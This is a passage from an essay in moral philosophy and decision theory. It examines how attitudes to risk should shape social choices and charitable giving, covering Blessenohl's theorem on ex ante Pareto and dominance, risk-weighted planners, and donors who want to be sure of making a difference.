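Other experiments have found different preferences. Norman Frohlich and colleagues found support for guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then raising the total. *Decisions behind the veil* reports wide support for utilitarianism and for fair equality of opportunity, with utilitarianism taking priority. UniDistance's *Moralisches Bewusstsein polarisiert Fairnessurteile* summarises a laboratory experiment in which stating moral views behind a veil made people less selfish but divided them more sharply over what was fair. People can put their own interests aside and still disagree about how much weight to give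 the worst off.

### Observers with nothing at stake

An outside observer is impartial in a different way from someone behind the veil, because none of the possible outcomes will happen to her. Frank and colleagues compared observers with people who took a passenger's or pedestrian's perspective. Their second experiment had 848 participants and set one passenger's life against one pedestrian's. Someone behind the veil would face the same 50% risk of death under either option, so neither would be better for her.

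When they had time to deliberate, most observers chose to sacrifice the passenger rather than the pedestrian. In the first experiment, where the car would hit the pedestrian unless it changed course, 38% sacrificed her. In the second, where the car had to steer towards her, 29% did. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* notes that most people who took the passenger's perspective still preferred to sacrifice the passenger.

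Observers may think that a passenger should bear more of the danger because she chose to travel by car, or that steering towards someone is worse than failing to avoid hitting them. Someone behind the veil who considers only her own chance of survival would ignore both reasons.

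## When everyone affected prefers the option that turns out worse

Passengers and pedestrians often want a self-driving car to do different things, so any policy will disappoint someone. The decision looks easier when everyone affected prefers the same option. According to ex ante Pareto, if everyone prefers one risky option to another before anyone knows the outcome, society should prefer it too. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* connects this principle to deference. If an official must defer to each person's attitude to risk when choosing for that person alone, it seems she must also defer to a preference they all share.

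The dominance principle seems just as secure. Society should not choose an option if another would lead to a better outcome whatever happens. If a planner would prefer the same option whether she saw a coin land heads or tails, she has no reason to wait for the toss before choosing.

These principles can conflict as soon as two people have different attitudes to risk.

### Ann and Bob

Ann is cautious and prefers 4 units of wellbeing for certain to a coin flip between 10 and 0. Bob likes risk and prefers a coin flip between 9 and 0 to 5 for certain. The risk function r(p) = p² would give Ann her preference, and r(p) = √p would give Bob his. Option 1 gives each of them the prospect they prefer, and Option 2 gives each of them the other one. The same coin flip settles both gambles.

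| | Heads (Ann, Bob) | Tails (Ann, Bob) | Worth to Ann | Worth to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 4, 9 | 4, 0 | 4 | 6.36 |
| Option 2 | 10, 5 | 0, 5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Both people prefer Option 1. But if it does not matter who gets what, so that 4 for Ann and 0 for Bob is exactly as good as 0 for Ann and 4 for Bob, then Option 2 is better however the coin lands. On heads, Option 2 gives the better-off person 10 instead of 9 and the worse-off person 5 instead of 4. On tails, it gives the better-off person 5 instead of 4, and the other person gets 0 either way. However, a planner who cared only about the worst off would consider the two options equally good on tails.

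This can happen even if Bob is risk neutral. If his sure amount were 4.2, he would prefer the flip, which has an expected value of 4.5, and Option 2 would still produce better results on both heads and tails.

### Blessenohl's theorem

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl proved in 2020 that the conflict is general. *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel 2024) restates his theorem. If we can compare different people's welfare on one scale, and reasonable people differ in their attitudes to risk, then three principles can't all be true: ex ante Pareto, dominance, and the principle that two outcomes are equally good if they contain the same welfare levels, whoever has them, which Blessenohl calls Constant Anonymity.

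Suppose a gamble is worth 3 to a cautious person and 5 to a bolder one. If the cautious person gets 4 for certain and the bolder person gets the gamble, both prefer this to the reverse. But swapping their prospects only changes who gets what, so by Constant Anonymity the two arrangements are equally good in every state of the world. Dominance then implies that they are equally good overall, while ex ante Pareto implies that the original is better. The same conflict arises whenever two people disagree about how much a gamble is worth.

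Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Richard Bradley have also derived conflicts between ex ante Pareto and other plausible principles when people are not risk neutral.

### Why the usual objections do not help

Philosophers and economists already had reasons to distrust ex ante Pareto. Two people may want to bet against each other because each is sure of winning, and a planner may doubt that their agreement matters much. People may also have less evidence than the planner, or be confused about what is good for them. Mongin and Pivato (2018) note that a planner can respect people's preferences both before and after the uncertainty is resolved if the probabilities are given, but not if people have to form their own.

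None of this applies to Ann and Bob. They and the planner agree that the coin is fair, and they know how good each result would be for them. If different attitudes to risk can be rational, neither is making a mistake. Cibinel restricts ex ante Pareto to cases like this, where he finds the principle very hard to resist.

Others object that ex ante Pareto ignores inequality. Suppose two risk-neutral people can either have 5 each or toss a coin, with 11 for the winner and nothing for the loser. Both prefer the toss, but an egalitarian may think it better for them to have 5 each, whoever would win. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey argues that anyone who wants to favour equality has to choose between ex ante Pareto and the usual requirements of rational choice. A utilitarian can avoid that conflict by ignoring inequality, but she can't avoid the conflict in Ann and Bob's case,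 because Option 2 has the higher total whether the coin lands heads or tails.

### Overriding people's attitudes

The planner could choose Option 2 and set aside Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk. If she treats both as risk neutral, she can say Option 2 is better for each of them, since it raises Ann's expected result from 4 to 5 and Bob's from 4.5 to 5.

In an unpublished 2021 paper described in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat offer some support for using a single risk attitude. They combine ex ante Pareto with a weaker principle related to dominance, which says that a planner should not choose an option if another is certain to produce both a higher total and a more equal distribution. They argue that she can be sure of satisfying both conditions only if she applies the same risk attitude to everyone, and that this attitude must be risk neutral or risk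 averse.

People with different attitudes to risk can all prefer the option that turns out worse. Suppose we change the example so that Ann's gamble is between 9 and 1 and Bob's sure amount is 4.5. Both still prefer Option 1, but Option 2 now has a higher total and a smaller gap between them on both heads and tails. The same problem can arise when people share a taste for risk. If Ann were as bold as Bob, both would rather toss a coin for 10 units, with nothing for the loser, than have 5.5 each.

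However, shared caution may not be enough. Mogensen adapts an example from Nebel in which two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, both have the risk function r(p) = p². Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the table shows how much wellbeing each person gets.

| | Tickets 1–89 (Afryea, Beom-seok) | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Worth to Afryea | Worth to Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | 1, 0 | 2.24, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
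| Gamble F | 1, 0 | 1, 2.24 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.022 |

Both people prefer Gamble F, although the two gambles give the same pair of amounts whichever ticket comes up. If the planner adds 0.001 to the worse-off person's amount in every column of Gamble E, E is certain to have a higher total and a smaller gap than F, but both people still prefer F. So if people follow Buchak's theory, Nissan-Rozen and Fiat's two conditions can conflict even when everyone has the same cautious attitude.

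The conflict can't arise if both people maximise the expected value of the same utility function and each further unit of wellbeing adds less utility than the last. An outcome with a higher total and a smaller gap between the two people then always has a higher sum of utilities, so at least one of them must prefer the option that is certain to produce it.

The main drawback of overriding people's attitudes to risk is that the planner imposes a gamble on Ann she would have refused and denies Bob one he wanted. Nissan-Rozen and Fiat accept that a duty to defer to known attitudes might undermine their argument.

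Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which a planner averages people's risk functions, giving more weight to those of cautious people, and applies the average to total welfare. But the planner can't favour Option 1 under any average, because Option 2 has the higher total whichever way the coin lands. Pettigrew accepts such results. He replies that anyone who aims at the highest total should choose an option that is sure to achieve it, and that utilitarians must sometimes override unanimous preferences anyway, when people disagree about probabilities. Mogensen objects that a planner who overrules everyone can't justify her method as a way of respecting their attitudes to risk, though he doesn't claim that the method gives the wrong answer.

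A planner who builds a collective attitude to risk while keeping ex ante Pareto faces another problem. In *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, Hayashi (2020) adds the natural requirement that society become more cautious when its members do. He proves that society must then always copy one individual's risk preferences, as long as people's rankings of riskless outcomes stay the same.

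### Choosing an option that is sure to turn out worse

The planner could instead give up dominance and, for each option, add up the value each person assigns to it. Option 1 then scores 4 + 6.36 = 10.36, against 7.5 for Option 2.

This respects both people's choices, but the planner can give Ann and Bob what they both want now only by not looking at the coin before she chooses, even when looking has no other downside. Once the coin has landed, Ann and Bob no longer agree. On heads, Ann would be better off with Option 2 and Bob with Option 1, and on tails the reverse is true. A planner who knew the result would therefore have no unanimous preference to follow, and would choose Option 2 because its outcome is better.

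A planner who defers to Ann and Bob also has to care about something besides how good the outcomes are. Mogensen argues that this makes deference to a whole group incompatible with consequentialism, given dominance and the assumption that it doesn't matter who gets what. Deference fits better with contractualism, since the planner can tell Ann and Bob that she chose what each of them would have chosen. A consequentialist will reply that she knowingly left them worse off as a pair.

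### Letting attitudes affect the value of an outcome

A planner who wants to keep both principles must say that Option 1 has the better outcome on at least one side of the coin. She can do this if the same amount of welfare counts for more or less depending on who receives it. This is also why Mongin and Pivato can combine the two kinds of judgement when probabilities are given, without contradicting Blessenohl.

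Cibinel calls one version the Risk-Priority View. It applies to people who maximise expected utility and whose utility functions reflect both their welfare and their attitudes to risk. The planner chooses a scale for each function and adds up the utilities. Suppose Ann's utility for *x* units of welfare is 5√(*x*/5) and Bob's is 5(*x*/5)², so 5 units count equally for both.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
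|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 12.6 |
| Option 2 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 8.5 |

Option 1 now has the better outcome on heads, because Bob's 9 units count as 16.2. Option 2 therefore no longer dominates, and the planner can follow the unanimous preference.

The drawback of this view is that it lets attitudes to risk affect choices that involve no risk. Cibinel illustrates this with an example inspired by one of Blessenohl's. A planner can give a fixed benefit either to a risk-neutral person or to a risk-averse one, and the other person gets nothing. On some versions of the view, she should give the benefit to the risk-neutral person if it is worth 10 units, give it to the risk-averse person if it is worth 2, and be indifferent if it is worth 5. It is hard to see why either person's attitude to risk should matter when the outcome of each choice is certain. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in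 *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, prove the related result that no way of evaluating people's situations can be rational, respect their preferences and also ignore their attitudes to risk where there is no risk.

Another possibility is that the original numbers left out part of Ann's and Bob's welfare. If people can value chances for their own sake, as Stefánsson and Bradley think, Ann may be worse off for having faced a gamble, even if she wins. Suppose facing her gamble lowers Ann's welfare by 2.5 units and facing his raises Bob's by 1.86. Ann and Bob then each rank the options by their own expected welfare. Option 1 has the higher total on both heads (14.86 against 12.5) and tails (5.86 against 2.5), so the conflict disappears.

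Cibinel doubts that attitudes to risk affect welfare in this way. He asks us to imagine that we care only about how well a certain person is doing, and we know she is in pain. We could learn that she is cautious and in less pain, or that she likes risk and is in more pain. It seems we should hope for less pain, whatever her attitude. But if attitudes to risk are part of welfare, then for some attitudes and amounts of pain we should be indifferent between the two. He grants that this argument isn't conclusive, and it is weaker against someone who says that living with a risk can be bad in itself.

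The planner could also consider how an outcome came about, not just the welfare in it. Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, offers a way out of Blessenohl's dilemma based on complaints like those Pettigrew's doctor tried to limit. Option 1 leaves nobody with a complaint, since both people preferred it. Option 2 leaves Bob with a complaint of 9 − 5 = 4 on heads, and Ann with one of 4 − 0 = 4 on tails. If these complaints make Option 2's outcomes bad enough, it is no longer sure to turn out better.

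On this approach, two outcomes can differ in value although every person is equally well off in both. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed that any such view must sometimes rank an outcome above one in which everyone is better off, on the common assumption that small changes in welfare do not cause sudden jumps in value. If one of two outcomes with the same welfare is better because of its history, everyone in it could lose a tiny amount of welfare and it would still be better. This may be tolerable if the loss is small and the complaints are serious. It is much less tolerable on what Cibinel calls the Unanimity Rule, which ranks outcomes only by whether people preferred the options that led to them. If everyone wanted a gamble and it left them all destitute, the rule still ranks that result above any outcome of the option they rejected.

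### A product with a risk setting

Suppose a savings app lets its million users set its attitude to risk, half choose like Ann and half like Bob, and a separate coin toss settles each gamble. Because the gambles are independent, the company can be almost certain that users will get about 4.25 units on average if it follows their settings, and about 5 if it gives each of them the other prospect. But getting the higher average means giving every user a prospect she rejected, which makes the setting useless. If the company follows the settings instead, it knowingly accepts a lower total, although it can fairly say that the users bear the results and got what they asked for. Weighting users' gains by their attitudes to risk would make the lower total look better, but the company would then have to consider who likes risk even when handing out a fixed bonus. The case for following the settings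 is strongest when only the users are at risk. If a loss would also fall on other people, ex ante Pareto requires their agreement too, and the users' settings don't provide it.

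## A donor who wants to be sure of making a difference

Users of a savings app bear the results of their own gambles, but when someone gives to charity, other people bear the results. A cautious donor may want to avoid a future in which those people fare badly, or to avoid giving money that turns out not to help.

Suppose a farming region is equally likely to have a drought or normal rain next year. If the donor does nothing, the region's wellbeing will be 0 in a drought and 10 with normal rain. Gift A pays for a clinic that adds 4 either way. Gift B pays for drought-resistant seed, which adds 10 to wellbeing in a drought but lowers it by 1 in a normal year, because the seed yields slightly less than ordinary seed.

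| | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Score with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The region after Gift A | 4 | 14 | 9 | 6.5 |
| The region after Gift B | 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.25 |
| Contribution of Gift A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Contribution of Gift B | 10 | −1 | 4.5 | 1.75 |

A donor who is cautious about the outcome scores Gift A at 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.5 and Gift B at 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 9.25, so she pays for the seed. A donor who is equally cautious about her own contribution scores Gift A at 4 and Gift B at −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75, so she pays for the clinic, although it has the lower expected value. The seed makes the donor's contribution riskier but the region's outcome less risky, because it does most good when the region would otherwise be worst off.

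Choosing the clinic doesn't prove that a donor cares about anything besides the region. A risk-seeking donor with r(p) = √p would also choose it for the region's sake, valuing the clinic at 11.07 and the alternative at 9.71, because only the clinic offers a chance of reaching 14.

### Splitting a gift between charities

Greaves and colleagues think that donors often defend their choices by appealing to risk aversion without noticing which kind of risk aversion they need. In one of their examples, Mustafa has $1,000 to give to a charity that distributes mosquito nets or one that treats parasitic worm infections. He thinks that the nets do slightly more good on average, but that each charity has a 50% chance of doing no good.

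Suppose the whole sum would add 11 units of wellbeing if spent on nets that work and 10 if spent on worm treatments that work, and that the two chances are independent. Giving everything to the nets has an expected value of 5.5. Splitting the money equally has a lower expected value, 5.25, but halves the chance of achieving nothing. If Mustafa has r(p) = p² and is cautious about his own contribution, he scores the nets at 2.75 and the split at 3.25, so he splits the money.

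Caution about the outcome gives him much less reason to do so, because his gift is a tiny part of everything that might go well or badly. If the value of everything else follows a bell curve and is independent of his gift, he will prefer to give the full $1,000 to the nets once the curve's standard deviation exceeds about 18 units, which is less than twice what his gift could add. Snowden (2015), in a report on whether caution justifies altruists in splitting their donations, goes further, arguing that risk aversion is unjustified in altruistic choices, so someone who gives only once should choose a single charity.

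Greaves and colleagues' other donor, Evie, can give her $1,000 to a health programme or to reducing the risk of human extinction, where it has perhaps one chance in a trillion trillion of making the difference. Caution about the difference she makes clearly favours the health programme. Caution about the overall outcome can favour either option, though it might be expected to favour preventing extinction. Buchak considers the second kind of caution in *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*.

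### Choosing a dominated gift

To show that caution about one's contribution conflicts with benevolence, Greaves and colleagues use a case in which even people with different attitudes to risk should agree. Without a gift, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Gift C adds 10 either way, so the world's value becomes 20 on heads and 10 on tails. Gift D adds nothing on heads and 20 plus a small bonus, *x*, on tails, so the world's value becomes 10 on heads and 20 + *x* on tails.

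Both gifts offer an even chance of 10 and of something better, and with Gift D the something better is larger. Gift D therefore stochastically dominates Gift C. But a donor with r(p) = p² who is cautious about her contribution scores Gift C at 10 and Gift D at a quarter of 20 + *x*, so she chooses Gift C unless *x* is at least 20. If *x* is 19, she turns down an even chance of 10 or 39 in favour of an even chance of 10 or 20. (Greaves and colleagues give a threshold of 2.5 for a donor whose utility is the square root of her contribution, but the correct figure is again 20.)

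They prove that some positive bonus will produce this result for every donor who always dislikes a wider spread in her contribution when the average stays the same, as long as her preferences don't jump when amounts change slightly. The claim that a benevolent person must prefer Gift D is a judgement. A defender can point out that Gift C does better on heads, and that a donor who is cautious about her contribution never chooses a gift that does worse whichever way the coin lands. But it is hard to see why someone who cares only about how good the world is should mind which side of the coin brings the better result.

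The same conflict can arise without the link in this case, which may look contrived, between the gift working and the world being otherwise worse off. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) proves that for any gamble with limited stakes and a positive average payoff, enough uncertainty about everything else makes accepting it stochastically dominant. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) had already shown a similar effect in choices between two gambles. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) considers people who care about the total value in the world and don't know how much there is apart from the effects of their own choice.

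Suppose the seed's success is now independent of how the rest of the world fares, and the value of everything else follows a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of 50 units. This distribution makes extreme results more likely than a bell curve does. The seed then stochastically dominates the clinic, but the donor who is cautious about her contribution still chooses the clinic.

She can reply that neither gift would dominate if she knew how the rest of the world would turn out, and that her ignorance of distant matters shouldn't decide where she gives. The reply has some force, but it makes her less like someone trying to improve the world as a whole.

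### Two donors who both play safe

Greaves and colleagues' second objection concerns donors who act separately. In a scaled-up version of their example, Rio and Renzo can each fund a safe project or a risky one. A safe project saves 20 lives but does harm as bad as 5 deaths. A risky project saves 40 lives or none, with equal probability, and if both men fund risky projects, exactly one will succeed.

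With r(p) = p², each man values his own contribution at 15 if he funds a safe project and 10 if he funds a risky one. Both therefore fund safe projects, which produce a total of 30, although two risky projects would certainly have produced 40. Two donors are enough to make that total certain because if one risky project fails, the other must succeed. Zhao's argument from everyone's choices used a long series to make the better total nearly certain.

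Talking wouldn't help them, since each would still contribute 15 by playing safe, whatever the other did. If they were cautious about the total instead, they might both play safe through a misunderstanding, because each would play safe if he expected the other to. But once they had agreed to fund two risky projects, neither would want to back out, since each would score the total at 40 if he kept to the agreement and 25 if he didn't.

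A combination of decisions is stable if nobody in the group would want to change their own decision, given what the others are doing. Greaves and colleagues call a group's preferences collectively defeating in the strong sense if, in some choice where everyone accepts the same probabilities, every stable combination is certain to turn out worse than another available one. They prove that this can't happen to people who maximise the expected value of the same utility function. The combination with the highest expected utility is stable because everyone ranks it highest, and no other combination can be certain to turn out better.

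The further claim that truly benevolent people can't defeat themselves in this way is a judgement, and Greaves and colleagues admit that their argument isn't conclusive. The hardest case they consider involves two people, Hong and Liu, who care only about the total number of lives saved. The table shows one version, listing the result on heads first and the result on tails second.

| | Liu chooses the first option | Liu chooses the second option |
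|---|---|---|
| Hong chooses the first option | 50, 150 | 5, 205 |
| Hong chooses the second option | 90, 90 | 45, 145 |

Hong's risk function is r(p) = p², while Liu is risk neutral. Each prefers her second option whatever the other does. But if both choose it, together they save five fewer lives than if both had chosen their first, whether the coin lands heads or tails. So people who differ only in how cautious they are about the outcome can fail in the same way as Rio and Renzo.

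Greaves and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. The first is that benevolence may require a particular attitude to risk, such as risk neutrality, in which case the argument also counts against much ordinary caution about outcomes. The second is that the definition of collective defeat should exclude failures due to differing attitudes, as it already excludes those due to differing beliefs. They add that Rio and Renzo have the same attitude, so only their concern with their own parts can explain the failure. The objection from dominance is more secure, since it involves only one donor.

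Rio and Renzo could also avoid the bad result by being cautious about what they achieve together. But Greaves and colleagues ask why the group should stop at two people. If it included everyone, Rio and Renzo would probably be back to caring about how the world turns out.

A similar problem arises for donors who dislike unknown probabilities. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mix. Bussaba and Rochana each choose an urn to bet on, and someone then draws one ball from each urn. Bussaba's bet succeeds if the ball from her urn is black, and Rochana's if the ball from hers is red. A successful bet saves 10 lives with the known urn or 12 with the unknown one. If both women choose the same urn, exactly one bet succeeds. But if each thinks her chance with the unknown urn could be as low as 40% and assumes the worst, she values that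 bet at 0.4 × 12 = 4.8 lives, compared with 0.5 × 10 = 5 for the known urn. So both choose the known urn, and together they save 10 lives instead of 12.

### Meaning, integrity and harm

Greaves and colleagues suspect that many donors who worry about achieving nothing want their own lives to be meaningful. They find this understandable but doubt that it is coherent if the meaning is supposed to come from being benevolent. That objection doesn't apply to a donor who openly wants something else, such as being able to look back on one definite achievement. They leave open whether such a preference is morally acceptable.

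Wanting to make a difference can have unattractive consequences even without risk. In another of their examples, Jon can help after a landslide. If it is severe, he will save 6 people and 14 will die. If it is mild, he will save 2 and 1 will die. Someone who wants to make the largest difference he can may hope for the severe landslide. Nobody would hope for a worse illness in order to gain more years of life by recovering from it. But Jon can't choose how bad the landslide is, and he should help in either case, so this preference needn't lead him to act badly.

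Some philosophers think a person's own part in events matters morally. Bernard Williams described a traveller, Jim, who can save a group of captives only by shooting one of them. Many people who think Jim should shoot also think he has strong reasons not to, and Williams connected such reasons with integrity. Greaves and colleagues accept that integrity can conflict with benevolence, but find it harder to defend donors on grounds of integrity, because donors usually intend their caution as a form of benevolence.

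A rule against harming people is a separate reason from a donor's caution about her contribution, so it doesn't justify that caution. The two can favour the same choice, as they do when the seed would leave the region slightly worse off in a normal year. But if the seed were improved so that it left the region no worse off in such a year, the objection about harm would disappear, and the cautious donor would still score the seed at 2.5 and choose the clinic. The two can also conflict, since Rio and Renzo's caution leads them to fund the projects that are certain to do harm.

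### Comparing every gift with doing nothing

To measure her contribution, a donor has to compare the result with what would have happened otherwise, usually if she had done nothing. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects that this gives inaction a special status that is hard to justify if only consequences matter. The comparison could also stop her from giving at all. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a storm that would kill 100 people, whether or not she gives. Her gift would save 4 lives but also disturb the weather, so that the storm happens if it otherwise wouldn't have, and doesn't happen if it otherwise would have. The gift's contribution is then equally likely to be 104 lives or −96. She scores this at −46, compared with 0 for doing nothing, so she keeps her money.

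She could ignore effects she can't predict, but she would then need a reason to be cautious about only some of the ways a gift might fail. St Jules adds that the view discourages people from persuading others to take fewer risks. If a large funder's risky programme might have done enormous good, getting the funder to drop it might be enormously harmful.

St Jules suggests several repairs. One is to list the world's possible results from worst to best, with and without the gift, and compare results of the same rank. The storm gift then improves the result at every rank by 4, so the donor makes it, and she also prefers Gift D to Gift C. But she still prefers the clinic to the seed, because the clinic improves both the worst and best results by 4, while the seed improves the worst by 9 and leaves the best unchanged. St Jules concedes that this repair loses some of the original view's appeal,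 since it no longer compares what happens with what would have happened in the same circumstances.

Another repair gives less than proportional weight to both large harms and large benefits, for example by using the arctangent of the contribution. This also lets the donor make the storm gift, but it worsens the dominance problem, because she would now choose Gift C over Gift D however large the bonus was.

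### What it does to a charity budget

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* uses Buchak's formula to compare the two kinds of caution for several real and hypothetical projects. When the formula gives extra weight to the worst states of the world, projects to prevent existential catastrophe come out well ahead of the alternatives, provided their benefits would last at least 10,000 years. When the extra weight goes to the worst differences a donor might make, even slight caution makes the riskier of these projects worse than doing nothing.

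Rethink Priorities describes degrees of caution by asking how high the chance of saving 1,000 people must be before someone prefers it to saving 10 for certain. A risk-neutral donor needs 1%, and one with r(p) = p² needs 10%. Under Rethink Priorities' model, a donor who needs 3% should not fund any of the catastrophe projects it covers. Campaigns to free hens from cages did well under nearly every kind and degree of caution. The researchers call the models works in progress, and the rankings depend heavily on guesses about how long benefits last and how much animals can suffer.

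In May 2026 the organisation launched a fund that pools donations and divides them among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities (2026) lists attitudes to risk among the uncertainties it modelled. A donor to such a fund may never learn what her own $1,000 did. If she wants to be sure of making a difference, she may therefore have to count what the whole fund achieves.

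She must also decide what counts as a difference. Rethink Priorities' researchers modelled donors who count only catastrophes that their money actually prevents, and others who count any reduction in the probability of one. For a cautious donor of the second kind, a project that is very likely to lower the risk and unlikely to raise it can still be a good choice. She can be nearly sure of having made a difference as she defines it, even though her gift will almost certainly never prevent a catastrophe.
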